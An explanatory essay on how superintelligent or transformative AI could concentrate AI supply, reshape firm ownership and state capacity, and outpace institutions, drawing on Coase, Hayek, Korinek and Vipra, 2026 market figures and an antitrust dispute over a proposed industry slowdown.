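# How superintelligence could upend markets and governments, and why institutions may lag behind the companies building AI

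## What is the claim, and which ideas does it rest on?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but economists and political scientists have begun to study how it, or something close to it, would change an economy and a state. They suggest that a few companies might control a resource every other business needs, income might shift from workers to the owners of machines, and governments might gain new powers or lose ones they have long relied on. They usually also argue that public institutions will adjust to these changes more slowly than the companies building the technology.

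AI may change market structure and incomes, it may change what states can do, and public institutions may adjust more slowly than companies. People often treat these three claims as one, but any of them could be true while the others are false.

AI could change a country's markets a great deal while hardly changing its government, or the other way round. In the first case, three companies might sell nearly all the AI and wages might collapse, but the tax office would still collect what people owe and the competition authority could still break up a company. In the second, dozens of firms might sell cheap, near-identical models at little profit, while the police use those models to watch every camera in the capital.

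Institutions can lag without either of these upheavals. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe a fraud-detection model that picked out fake firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the model's flags. Slow institutions may also do little harm. *AGI and World Government* (2026) is a working note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It lists one possible outcome in which bottlenecks hold AI back, rivals soon catch up with the leader and governments cope without much difficulty.

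The claim that institutions may lag is about their speed relative to the companies building AI. A government could adjust faster than any government before it and still fall behind those companies. "Adjusting" can mean writing rules for AI or using AI inside a ministry, and a state might be good at one and bad at the other.

Still, there are reasons to expect the claims to be true or false together. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on Luigi Zingales's 2017 argument that companies which dominate their markets have both the means and good reason to seek political influence, and that their market power and political power then reinforce each other. If that is right, a change in markets will soon affect politics too. But AI might make governments either much stronger or much weaker, and evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

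### What counts as AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any cognitive task a human can do. An AGI working for a small accountancy firm could keep the books, calm down an angry client and learn new payroll software, as a competent employee would. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best people in each field. A superintelligent system would diagnose a patient's puzzling rash better than the leading specialist in that disease, and would also draft a better appeal against the patient's tax bill than the leading tax lawyer.

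Writers assume different levels of AI capability. Bullock and colleagues work with "Expert AGI", a system that would match or outdo nine in ten skilled adults at many kinds of mental work. They take the term from a six-level scale that runs from no AI to superhuman. Expert AGI falls well short of superintelligence, so an argument that needs only Expert AGI rests on a much weaker assumption.

Economists mostly prefer the term transformative AI, which also covers the technology's effect on production. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, define it as AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can do and so changes how production and coordination can be organised. At an insurance company today, a claim passes from a call handler to an assessor and perhaps to a lawyer. Transformative AI could do each of those jobs, and the insurer would have little reason to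 keep dividing the work that way.

The term "transformative AI" is ambiguous. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's wording sounds like AGI, but they also borrow the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain that phrase in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) as millions of systems at or beyond the level of the world's brightest minds in virtually every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. That is much closer to superintelligence. A result about "transformative AI" may therefore depend on which of the two its author meant.

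### Why firms, markets and governments might change at all

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms make most of a market's sales. A town's grocery market is concentrated if two supermarkets make nearly all the sales, unlike a hairdressing market split among thirty hairdressers. Economists' explanations of why companies and governments exist help show why AI could change market concentration or the reach of a government.

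In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why companies exist if markets coordinate production so well. He noted that a worker moves from one department to another because of an order, not because a price changed. He argued that companies exist because using a market has costs. A buyer must find out the going prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and a long contract must leave details open because nobody can foresee them all. Employment replaces this series of bargains with a single one, in which the worker agrees to follow a manager's directions within limits. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding partners, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing agreements. When someone hires a builder, these include the time spent phoning around, negotiating what the quote covers and checking the work.

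Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, included government in the same comparison, calling it "in a sense, a super-firm (but of a very special kind)". When factory smoke harms too many people for each to bargain with the owner, and no single company could sensibly manage all the activities affected, regulation may be the cheapest remedy. Governments can also avoid much of the negotiation because they can seize property and use the police. But Coase did not conclude that regulation is usually the best remedy, because administering it also costs money, and officials write rules under political pressure and without competition.

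In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the information never exists in one place. It is scattered among people like the shipper who knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and much of it cannot go into statistics. Prices let people adjust to changes without collecting all this information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

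Taken together, Coase's and Hayek's ideas suggest that markets, companies and government agencies are rival ways of getting knowledge to decision-makers and holding people to their agreements. A technology that makes both tasks much easier could change which of the three does them best. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a café franchise, where the local manager knows the neighbourhood's tastes and headquarters does not. If AI can turn the manager's know-how into data that headquarters can use, there is less reason to leave decisions to the manager. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their chapter, Goldfarb grants that AI might centralise power in this way but says it might instead decentralise it.

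AI may well make bargaining easier, which favours markets, and monitoring easier, which favours large organisations, so the theory alone doesn't determine which will gain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by the economist Samuel Hammond, cites work by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines spread, politicians could monitor distant officials more closely, and the federal bureaucracy grew. Hammond's later example is ride-hailing apps, which made it easy for passengers to find and rate drivers. In cities such as New York, by *AI and Leviathan*'s rough figures, taxis fell from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years. Much of the job of policing drivers passed from a public commission to private platforms. I would not put much weight on two cases, but they show that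 falling transaction costs can enlarge a government's role or shrink it.

How well a government does its share of the work depends on its state capacity, which is its ability to tax, gather information, administer and enforce decisions. For example, when a landlord rents out a flat for cash and doesn't declare the income, the tax office in some countries will write to the landlord within the year, while in others no official will ever learn that the flat exists.

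A more capable state is not always better for the people living under it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the balance between state and society in which liberty survives. They call a state too weak to keep order an absent Leviathan, and one that overpowers its society a despotic Leviathan. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI models to score the power of state and society in different countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scored about 3.2 for both, while Colombia in 2019 scored about 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society. Britain and the United States ended inside the corridor, and China after 1949 moved out of it into state dominance. These scores are language models' interpretations of history, so they are more useful as illustrations than as measurements.

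### Where the argument comes from

Hammond's essays, published in August and September 2023, combined most of these ideas early. Hammond worried that technology was changing faster than institutions could adapt, and that AI would spread through private business sooner than through government, leaving liberal states weaker relative to the societies they govern. In the third essay, Hammond offers a scenario of how this could unfold in the United States up to the 2040s, presented as informed speculation.

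Economists have raised similar concerns. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warned that AGI could concentrate economic power in the hands of those who control it, and that change could come faster than political institutions can adapt. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, held a conference at Stanford that produced sixteen papers on transformative AI. The organisers asked contributors to assume that the technology exists and work out the consequences. Not all of the results point to upheaval. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise them, Pascual Restrepo's model has labour's share of income approaching zero, while Ben Jones finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would slow innovation even if intelligence were unlimited.

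Work on the politics soon followed. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argued that fear of malicious superintelligence had overshadowed political and economic dangers that deserve attention in their own right. Bullock, Hammond and colleagues asked whether AGI would push free societies towards a state that is too powerful (the "despotic Leviathan") or too weak (the "absent Leviathan"). *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) examined how power shifts between states, businesses and AI systems themselves. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argued that AI's enormous capital needs have given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the regulator meant to oversee it.

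By July 2026 the concern had become mainstream among economists. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a call for urgent preparation signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that it had nearly 2,000 signatories within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, who was then on leave at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, but that AI might give them only a few years. The signatures are evidence that experts are worried, but not of how quickly any government will move.

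That last question has had the least formal study. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) summarizes the economics of transformative AI as work on growth, concentration and distribution, a list that leaves out how fast governments act. Agrawal and colleagues describe a "dangerous gap" between fast-moving capabilities and slow-moving institutions, but they present it as a reason for research and do not derive it from a model.

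### What exists in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. These and other leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released. A company's use of its own models in-house, released or not, is called internal deployment. Because of it, an official who tries the public version may be judging a weaker model than the ones its makers already use. Current models can work as agents, which means that a person sets a goal and the software plans the steps, writes and runs the code, and fixes what breaks. Agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

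Full superintelligence does not exist, though some forecasters expect it within a few years. Nobody can observe the economy or government that the claim describes, so much of the case rests on theory and on partial evidence from weaker systems. A model that assumes transformative AI can show what would follow from it, but not that it will arrive. Data from today's economy measure the effects of weaker systems, which may not indicate what superintelligence would do. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported on a revised study of AI and employment. It found no widespread displacement of workers, but the employment gap it links to AI among young workers had widened to 19%. These findings could be the first sign of a great change or the modest effect of a useful tool.

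AI's economic effect depends on more than how good the models are. Bullock and colleagues warn against confusing what AI can do with where people use it, and confusing use with economic effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reviewed predictions about work and attributed their sharp disagreement to several unknowns, including how fast capabilities improve, how quickly businesses adopt them, how far AI can substitute for human labour and what the models will cost.

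## Will a few companies control the supply of advanced AI?

A leading AI model costs a great deal to train but very little to use one more time. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains how that difference could lead to one company, or a handful, supplying AI to the whole economy. But Korinek and Vipra wrote during something close to a price war, so their paper also contains much of the evidence that no company had yet won.

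### Why big suppliers have lower costs

An AI company pays once for pre-training, which produces a general-purpose model. It pays again, usually much less, for fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular job such as drafting contracts. It then pays a small amount for the computing power to answer each query. Its average cost per query is the cost of pre-training and fine-tuning divided by the number of queries, plus the computing cost of one query.

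Suppose a company spends $10 billion to develop a model and $0.002 to answer each query. If customers send one trillion queries, development costs $0.01 per query, and the average total cost is $0.012. With ten trillion queries, development costs $0.001 per query, and the average total cost falls to $0.003. The company could then charge $0.004 per query and make a $10 billion profit. At that price, a rival with an equally good model but a tenth as many queries would lose $8 billion.

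The same arithmetic limits how many companies a market can support. Suppose customers send ten trillion queries and pay $0.006 for each. After running costs, that leaves $40 billion, enough for four companies to each develop a $10 billion model. If a next-generation model costs $40 billion to develop and demand stays the same, the market can support only one company. If the number of queries also quadruples, it can still support four. Korinek and Vipra expect both development costs and demand to grow but say it is unclear which will grow faster, and much of the disagreement about concentration is over that question.

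Outsiders can only estimate the fixed costs, and the estimates vary a lot. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of an earlier version of the paper, puts the cost of training Google's Gemini at $650 million. The November 2024 version puts the cost of computing for Gemini Ultra at $130 million. Both figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's computing and spending. It is clearer that spending on computing for the leading systems had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years.

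A general-purpose model also offers economies of scope, which are savings from using one asset to make many products. The same model can proofread a letter, plan a holiday and find a bug in a payroll program. A general AI company can therefore spread the cost of training over customers in many trades, while a firm that trains a model only for lawyers has to recover the whole cost from lawyers.

### Scarce chips, data and people

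A newcomer needs more than money to reach the frontier of AI, because the inputs it must buy are scarce. Nearly every company that trained a leading model in 2023 bought its chips from Nvidia, which by one bank's estimate had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips.

Data is harder to get than it used to be. The first companies collected text from an open internet, but 79% of American news sites in one sample later blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software, so a late entrant may not be able to collect what the early ones have. Google and Meta can also use data from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and keep competitors from getting it. New companies also have to pay researchers extra to leave a market leader, because researchers prefer to work where the chips and other good researchers are.

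Korinek and Vipra list forces that could loosen each of these constraints. Nvidia's profits give other chipmakers a reason to build more, and governments are subsidising chip production. AI companies can ease a shortage of data by training on synthetic data (computer-generated text or problems), but generating it takes computing power and so increases their need for chips. Ordinary businesses also hold valuable data. A manufacturer with twenty years of records on its machines can use them to bargain with an AI company that wants to sell it a specialised model.

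### Could the market tip to one company?

A market tips when one supplier's advantage attracts so many customers that the others give up. Several digital platform markets have tipped. Many companies entered and lost money for years, most then failed, and the one or two survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

The comparison with AI is only partly convincing. People join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when a neighbour signs up. Users' conversations provide training data, but Korinek and Vipra don't think this is the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that extra data can favour the company that is behind if each new batch improves a model much less than the one before. The remaining forces that could concentrate the market are economies of scale and scope, and habit, since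 people used to one assistant tend to stay with it.

Low prices are weaker evidence against tipping than they seem, because a price war may be the stage before a monopoly. When two companies sell near-identical products, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price reaches the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition. In the invented example, it would push the price to $0.002, and neither company would recover any of its $10 billion. They could continue only as long as investors covered the losses.

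Vertical integration, in which one firm owns several stages of supply, can also lead to concentration. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres, trains Gemini and puts it into Gmail. This can lower prices, because separate chip, cloud and model companies would each add a profit margin, while an integrated firm can add just one. But a firm that controls data centres can refuse space to a competing model company or charge it more, and a firm that owns an email program can make its own model the default.

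Companies can get some of the same control through investments and contracts. Microsoft put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, while developing competing models of its own. In October 2024, OpenAI asked its new investors, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. Google's parent, Alphabet, has invested in Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Alphabet's Gemini. Alphabet and Amazon both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's growth (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). A company with a stake in two competing products has somewhat less reason to make them compete hard, so the number of AI companies may overstate the number of independent rivals.

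### When a lead helps to widen itself

A company whose AI is good at programming and research can use it to build the next model. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and its better model lets its researchers work one and a half times as fast as the other's. In a year it does work that would take the other company eighteen months, so its lead grows to a year.

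The loop works only if further progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly. If problems at the frontier take 50% more effort than the ones the follower is working on, the leader's speed advantage disappears and the gap stays at six months. Followers can also often imitate the leader, which is usually easier than making discoveries. But if the loop is strong enough, it could produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI advances rapidly because AI itself does the research, and the first company to get there might never lose its lead.

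Such a company might also keep its best model for itself. Selling access brings in revenue, but it also gives competitors' engineers the same research tool. If the company thinks its research lead is worth more than the sales, it will release a weaker model and use the stronger one internally. The leading labs have unreleased models, so they may be further apart than their public models suggest. These models don't prove that the labs are protecting a research lead, since a lab may also hold a model back because safety tests are unfinished or the model is expensive to run.

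A slower loop works even if AI contributes nothing to research. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes how better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes better AI. A newcomer can break into this loop if it finds rich enough backers. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three on a widely used ranking.

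### How the first leader lost its lead

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. *AI monopolies* summarized this early version and warned that the market might become "extremely concentrated", with one or two providers controlling a significant part of the economy. But in October 2024, INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a plain-language account of the research, counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra's paper counted 16 labs the next month.

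The original GPT-4 was some twenty months old by then, so the count doesn't show that all 16 were equals at the frontier. A ranking in which people choose the better of two models' answers gives a closer comparison. In November 2024, OpenAI's top model had about a 58% chance of beating the fourth-ranked company's. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under twenty months, and observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs.

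Customers moved more slowly than the technology, and OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its competitors. At the end of 2023, its own products and the Microsoft products built on its models took 69% of spending on generative AI, and Google took 7%.

### The market in 2026

Customers have also moved since then. According to You and Bye, OpenAI's revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, tripled from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Anthropic overtook a much larger OpenAI in less than two years, which is evidence against the idea that being first secures a lasting lead.

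Together the two companies had about $105 billion of a market approaching $200 billion, a little over half. OpenAI's models alone had a larger share in 2023, so the leaders' share fell while the cost of competing rose enormously. The fall could be smaller than it looks, because the estimates come from different analysts who may not count the same things.

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than their published figures suggest. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections. But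 the companies count revenue differently, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its share of some such sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion. Anthropic would then have about 54% of the two companies' combined revenue, rather than the 62% implied by the published figures.

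It is harder to tell whether the price war is over. Revenue can rise because customers buy more or because they pay more, and a run rate doesn't separate the two. Anthropic has reportedly told investors it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, which would mean its prices are now comfortably above its running costs. Mills advises caution, because the profit doesn't count the cost of the shares Anthropic gives its staff and mostly predates its largest computing contracts.

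Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit what the leading AI companies can charge. Meta gave its Llama models away partly because it earns its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its own sales. In December 2026 the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. A bank that wants AI to sort its customers' letters can use a free model from last spring and pay only for the computing, but a drug company that wants the best available research assistant has to pay for a closed model. The leading companies therefore make their profit on work that only the newest models can do, and they have to keep spending to stay ahead.

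Few companies could now match that spending. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, about eleven times its annual revenue run rate. Nearly all of it is for computing, and the company expects $451.6 billion to come due by the end of 2030. Some of the computing will serve customers, so not all of this is a fixed cost like the one in the invented example, but Anthropic has committed the money before knowing how many customers it will have. Its filing also warned that its growth may slow sharply. High fixed costs keep small companies out, but they can also bring down a large company that overestimates demand.

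The big technology companies build most of the data centres. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth helps newcomers only if the established companies haven't already reserved the new capacity, but contracts like Anthropic's reserve it years ahead.

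Chinese companies face a tighter limit on computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) found that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites is a poor way to measure the gap between the countries, and Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier despite the shortage. If they fell further behind, or stopped giving their models away, American companies would lose the competitors that do most to hold down the price of older capabilities.

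### What antitrust law can do

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, mergers that are likely to reduce competition substantially, and exclusionary tactics to gain or keep a monopoly. It doesn't prohibit being the only supplier, so a company that becomes one because its costs are lowest and its research is fastest may not have broken the law.

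Breaking the company up could be expensive too. If the hypothetical supplier of ten trillion queries were split into ten equal companies, each developing its own model, the average cost per query would rise from $0.003 to $0.012. That increase makes the case for a break-up weaker than it would be against a cartel of bakeries, though customers might still gain if the monopolist had been charging $0.02, or if ten research teams found something that one would have missed.

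Antitrust authorities have more grounds to act when companies buy or form partnerships with one another. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud providers and AI companies. But AI companies can sometimes avoid a formal merger. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Authorities looked into whether this was effectively a takeover. Korinek and Vipra propose giving authorities stronger powers to stop such deals in advance, because even if a court undoes a merger years later, people will still know the business secrets they learned.

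Some other remedies go beyond traditional antitrust enforcement. A regulator could treat AI like electricity and require a supplier to offer similar customers the same terms, which would accept the monopoly but limit how it behaves. INET also suggests government-funded computing for universities and small companies. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires large platforms, or "gatekeepers", to share some data and make their services work with others'. Korinek and Vipra note that a company must meet the criteria for three years before it counts as a gatekeeper. In that time, OpenAI could have lost its lead to Anthropic.

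Enforcement also depends on who decides which cases to bring. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes a Supreme Court decision that left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department, the other antitrust agency, is. A president who likes or dislikes a particular AI company now has more influence over whether the FTC sues it.

### The dispute over an agreement to slow down

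Antitrust law may also stop AI companies from slowing down together, which many people want them to do. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that gives subscribers less for their money, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

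The plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down by itself, but object to companies agreeing to do so jointly, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The court will therefore have to decide whether an essay and three public replies amount to an agreement. The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That pressure helps explain why the companies would want an agreement, and it is also the best reason to think separate decisions won't produce a slowdown.

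Courts judge many agreements between companies under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Safety may not count as one of those benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering would endanger the public. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case as a reason agencies arguably can't trade competition for safety. Companies could defend sharing safety test results much more easily than agreeing not to release a new model before a certain date.

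Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes lobbying of Congress and regulators that went further than Amodei's essay, seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Senators had also tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into a defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

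The request drew considerable distrust. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, though Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Economics gives their view some support. If the four companies in the invented market all agreed to put off the $40 billion model, each would save a great deal of money and none would have to fear being the one driven out. Companies would gain from such an agreement whether or not they sincerely worried about safety.

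Most of the Chamber's experts rejected a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't attach names to individual answers, so these are only a sample of informed opinion. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give advisory opinions. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. These routes don't guarantee protection for an explicit pact to slow down, because an agency letter doesn't stop private customers from suing.

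The legal argument reflects a disagreement about whether competition makes AI safer. The European Union's top antitrust enforcer believes it reduces the risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Korinek and Vipra worry that companies racing one another will skimp on safety research, and they accept that governments may have to give up some competition if AI becomes dangerous enough. Their own remedies for concentration could also make AI less safe. Open-weight releases and compulsory sharing of research would help rivals catch up with a leader, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is on thousands of computers.

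## Would AI make other firms larger and more centralised, or smaller and more numerous?

Even if only a few companies supply advanced AI, the businesses that buy it could become larger or smaller. A bakery chain might use AI to run a thousand shops from one office, while an independent baker might use it to handle the purchasing and marketing that a chain has whole departments for. Both could happen at once in different trades.

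Hayek's point about scattered knowledge applies to a big company, such as a café chain, as well as to a country. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig separate two difficulties. The first is that much of what a branch manager knows is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't easily write down or hand over. The second is that even if every manager handed it over, head office couldn't take it all in, because people can think about only so much at a time. AI might ease both difficulties, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model to work out what that would mean for who owns and runs the branches.

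### Who should own the cafés?

Central control is useful when one branch's decisions affect another's. A head office can arrange for two nearby cafés to share a delivery van, or to avoid running the same promotion in the same week. Central control also simplifies communication. Ten managers who report to a head office need ten lines of contact, but they would need ninety if each had to brief all the others.

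The drawback is that managers may put less effort into things no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. In the model, a headquarters and two managers first agree who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much to invest, and finally they bargain over the proceeds. If a manager owns the café, learning local tastes also strengthens their bargaining position, because they could leave the chain and run the café alone. A manager who doesn't own the café lacks that option.

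Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the Shapley value, a standard way to divide joint earnings, to model the bargaining between headquarters and two managers. Each party receives the average of what it adds to earnings across every possible order of joining the business. In a third of the orders, a manager joins last and adds to what headquarters and the other manager could earn together. In a sixth, the manager joins second, after headquarters, and adds to what headquarters could earn alone. In the remaining half, headquarters hasn't joined yet, so the manager adds only what one person could earn alone.

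How hard the managers work then depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the fraction of the effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters.

Suppose an hour of effort adds $60 when a manager works with headquarters and one café, and that λ is 1.5 and α is 0.1. If headquarters owns both cafés, the hour adds $90 to their partnership, and the manager gets a sixth of that, or $15. If the manager owns the café, the hour adds $60 to the partnership and $6 to what the manager could earn alone. The manager gets a sixth of the $60 and half of the $6, or $13. The manager also gets a third of what the hour adds to the whole business, which is the same in both cases. With these numbers, managers have more reason to work hard when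 headquarters owns the cafés. If α were 0.5, a manager who owned the café would get $25, which is more than the $15 they get when headquarters owns it, so they would work harder as an owner.

Central ownership gives managers a stronger incentive to invest whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns everything, so above that threshold central ownership is sure to produce the larger joint surplus. Below it, either form of ownership could be better, depending on whether headquarters' extra investment outweighs the effort that managers hold back.

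All this assumes that headquarters can own everything a café needs. If the manager's knowledge can't be transferred, as Hayek believed, owning a second café doesn't help headquarters bargain with the first manager, because a café is useless without the person who knows how to run it. The coordination gain no longer affects the bargain, and central ownership only takes away the managers' fallback, so the model always favours local ownership.

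AI could change this by turning the manager's knowledge into data. It can read old records, learn an expert's habits from transcripts, and find patterns no one had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a retailer can now work that out from sales records. Headquarters can then own both the knowledge and the oven, and central ownership is again sure to win if λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

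Codifying knowledge makes central ownership possible, but not necessarily better. In a simpler version of the model with a single local entrepreneur, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig presented at the 2025 Stanford conference, the better ownership arrangement for transferable knowledge depends on whose investment is more productive.

### How many branches can head office follow?

Suppose the chain has N cafés but headquarters can process information about only K of them. It gets the coordination gain on those K. The managers of the other cafés lose their fallback and get nothing in return, so the gain on the cafés that headquarters can follow has to make up for the rest. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure to win when

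λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.1, the threshold is 2.24 if headquarters can follow five cafés and 1.40 if it can follow eight. A coordination gain of 1.5 therefore fails the test at five and passes it at eight. The only change is that headquarters can keep track of more cafés. As before, failing the test at five doesn't prove that the managers should own their cafés.

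Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why AI is increasing K. By 2025, leading models could take in between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once, and could search much larger collections for relevant facts. A model can read ten branches' sales records before opening time every morning, which a regional director would struggle to do.

The formula shows the direction of AI's effect but not its timing, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ, α or K for any real company. They also assume that λ is the same for every combination of cafés, although two on the same street probably gain more from coordination than two at opposite ends of the country. Their prediction of larger firms and more concentrated industries goes beyond the model, which covers only who owns and controls the parts of a business, since a tightly run chain may still have dozens of competitors.

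### Cookies, Walmart and the decline of the small shop

Retailers began moving decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

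Walmart did something similar on a far larger scale. From 1987 it linked every store to its headquarters by satellite, so staff at headquarters could see what each store was selling. By 1991 its system was generating restocking orders for each store, and central managers decided what each store would carry.

American retailing became much more concentrated over the same period. The four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that links such increases to spending on information technology.

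These figures fit the model, but transformative AI can't have caused them, since it doesn't exist yet. Most of the change came before ChatGPT, and the Mrs. Fields system applied rules that people had written for it. Big chains also grew for reasons that have little to do with where knowledge is held, such as cheaper imports and the bargaining power that comes with large orders. The history is good evidence that retailers will centralise decisions when computers make it possible. It is weaker evidence about the effects of AI, because a corner shop can rent AI by the month but could not have bought a satellite network in 1987.

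A firm can also have high sales without having many workers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research finding that firms investing heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales rather than staff. AI could take this much further. Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted billion-dollar companies run by one person, which would be very large by revenue but tiny by employment.
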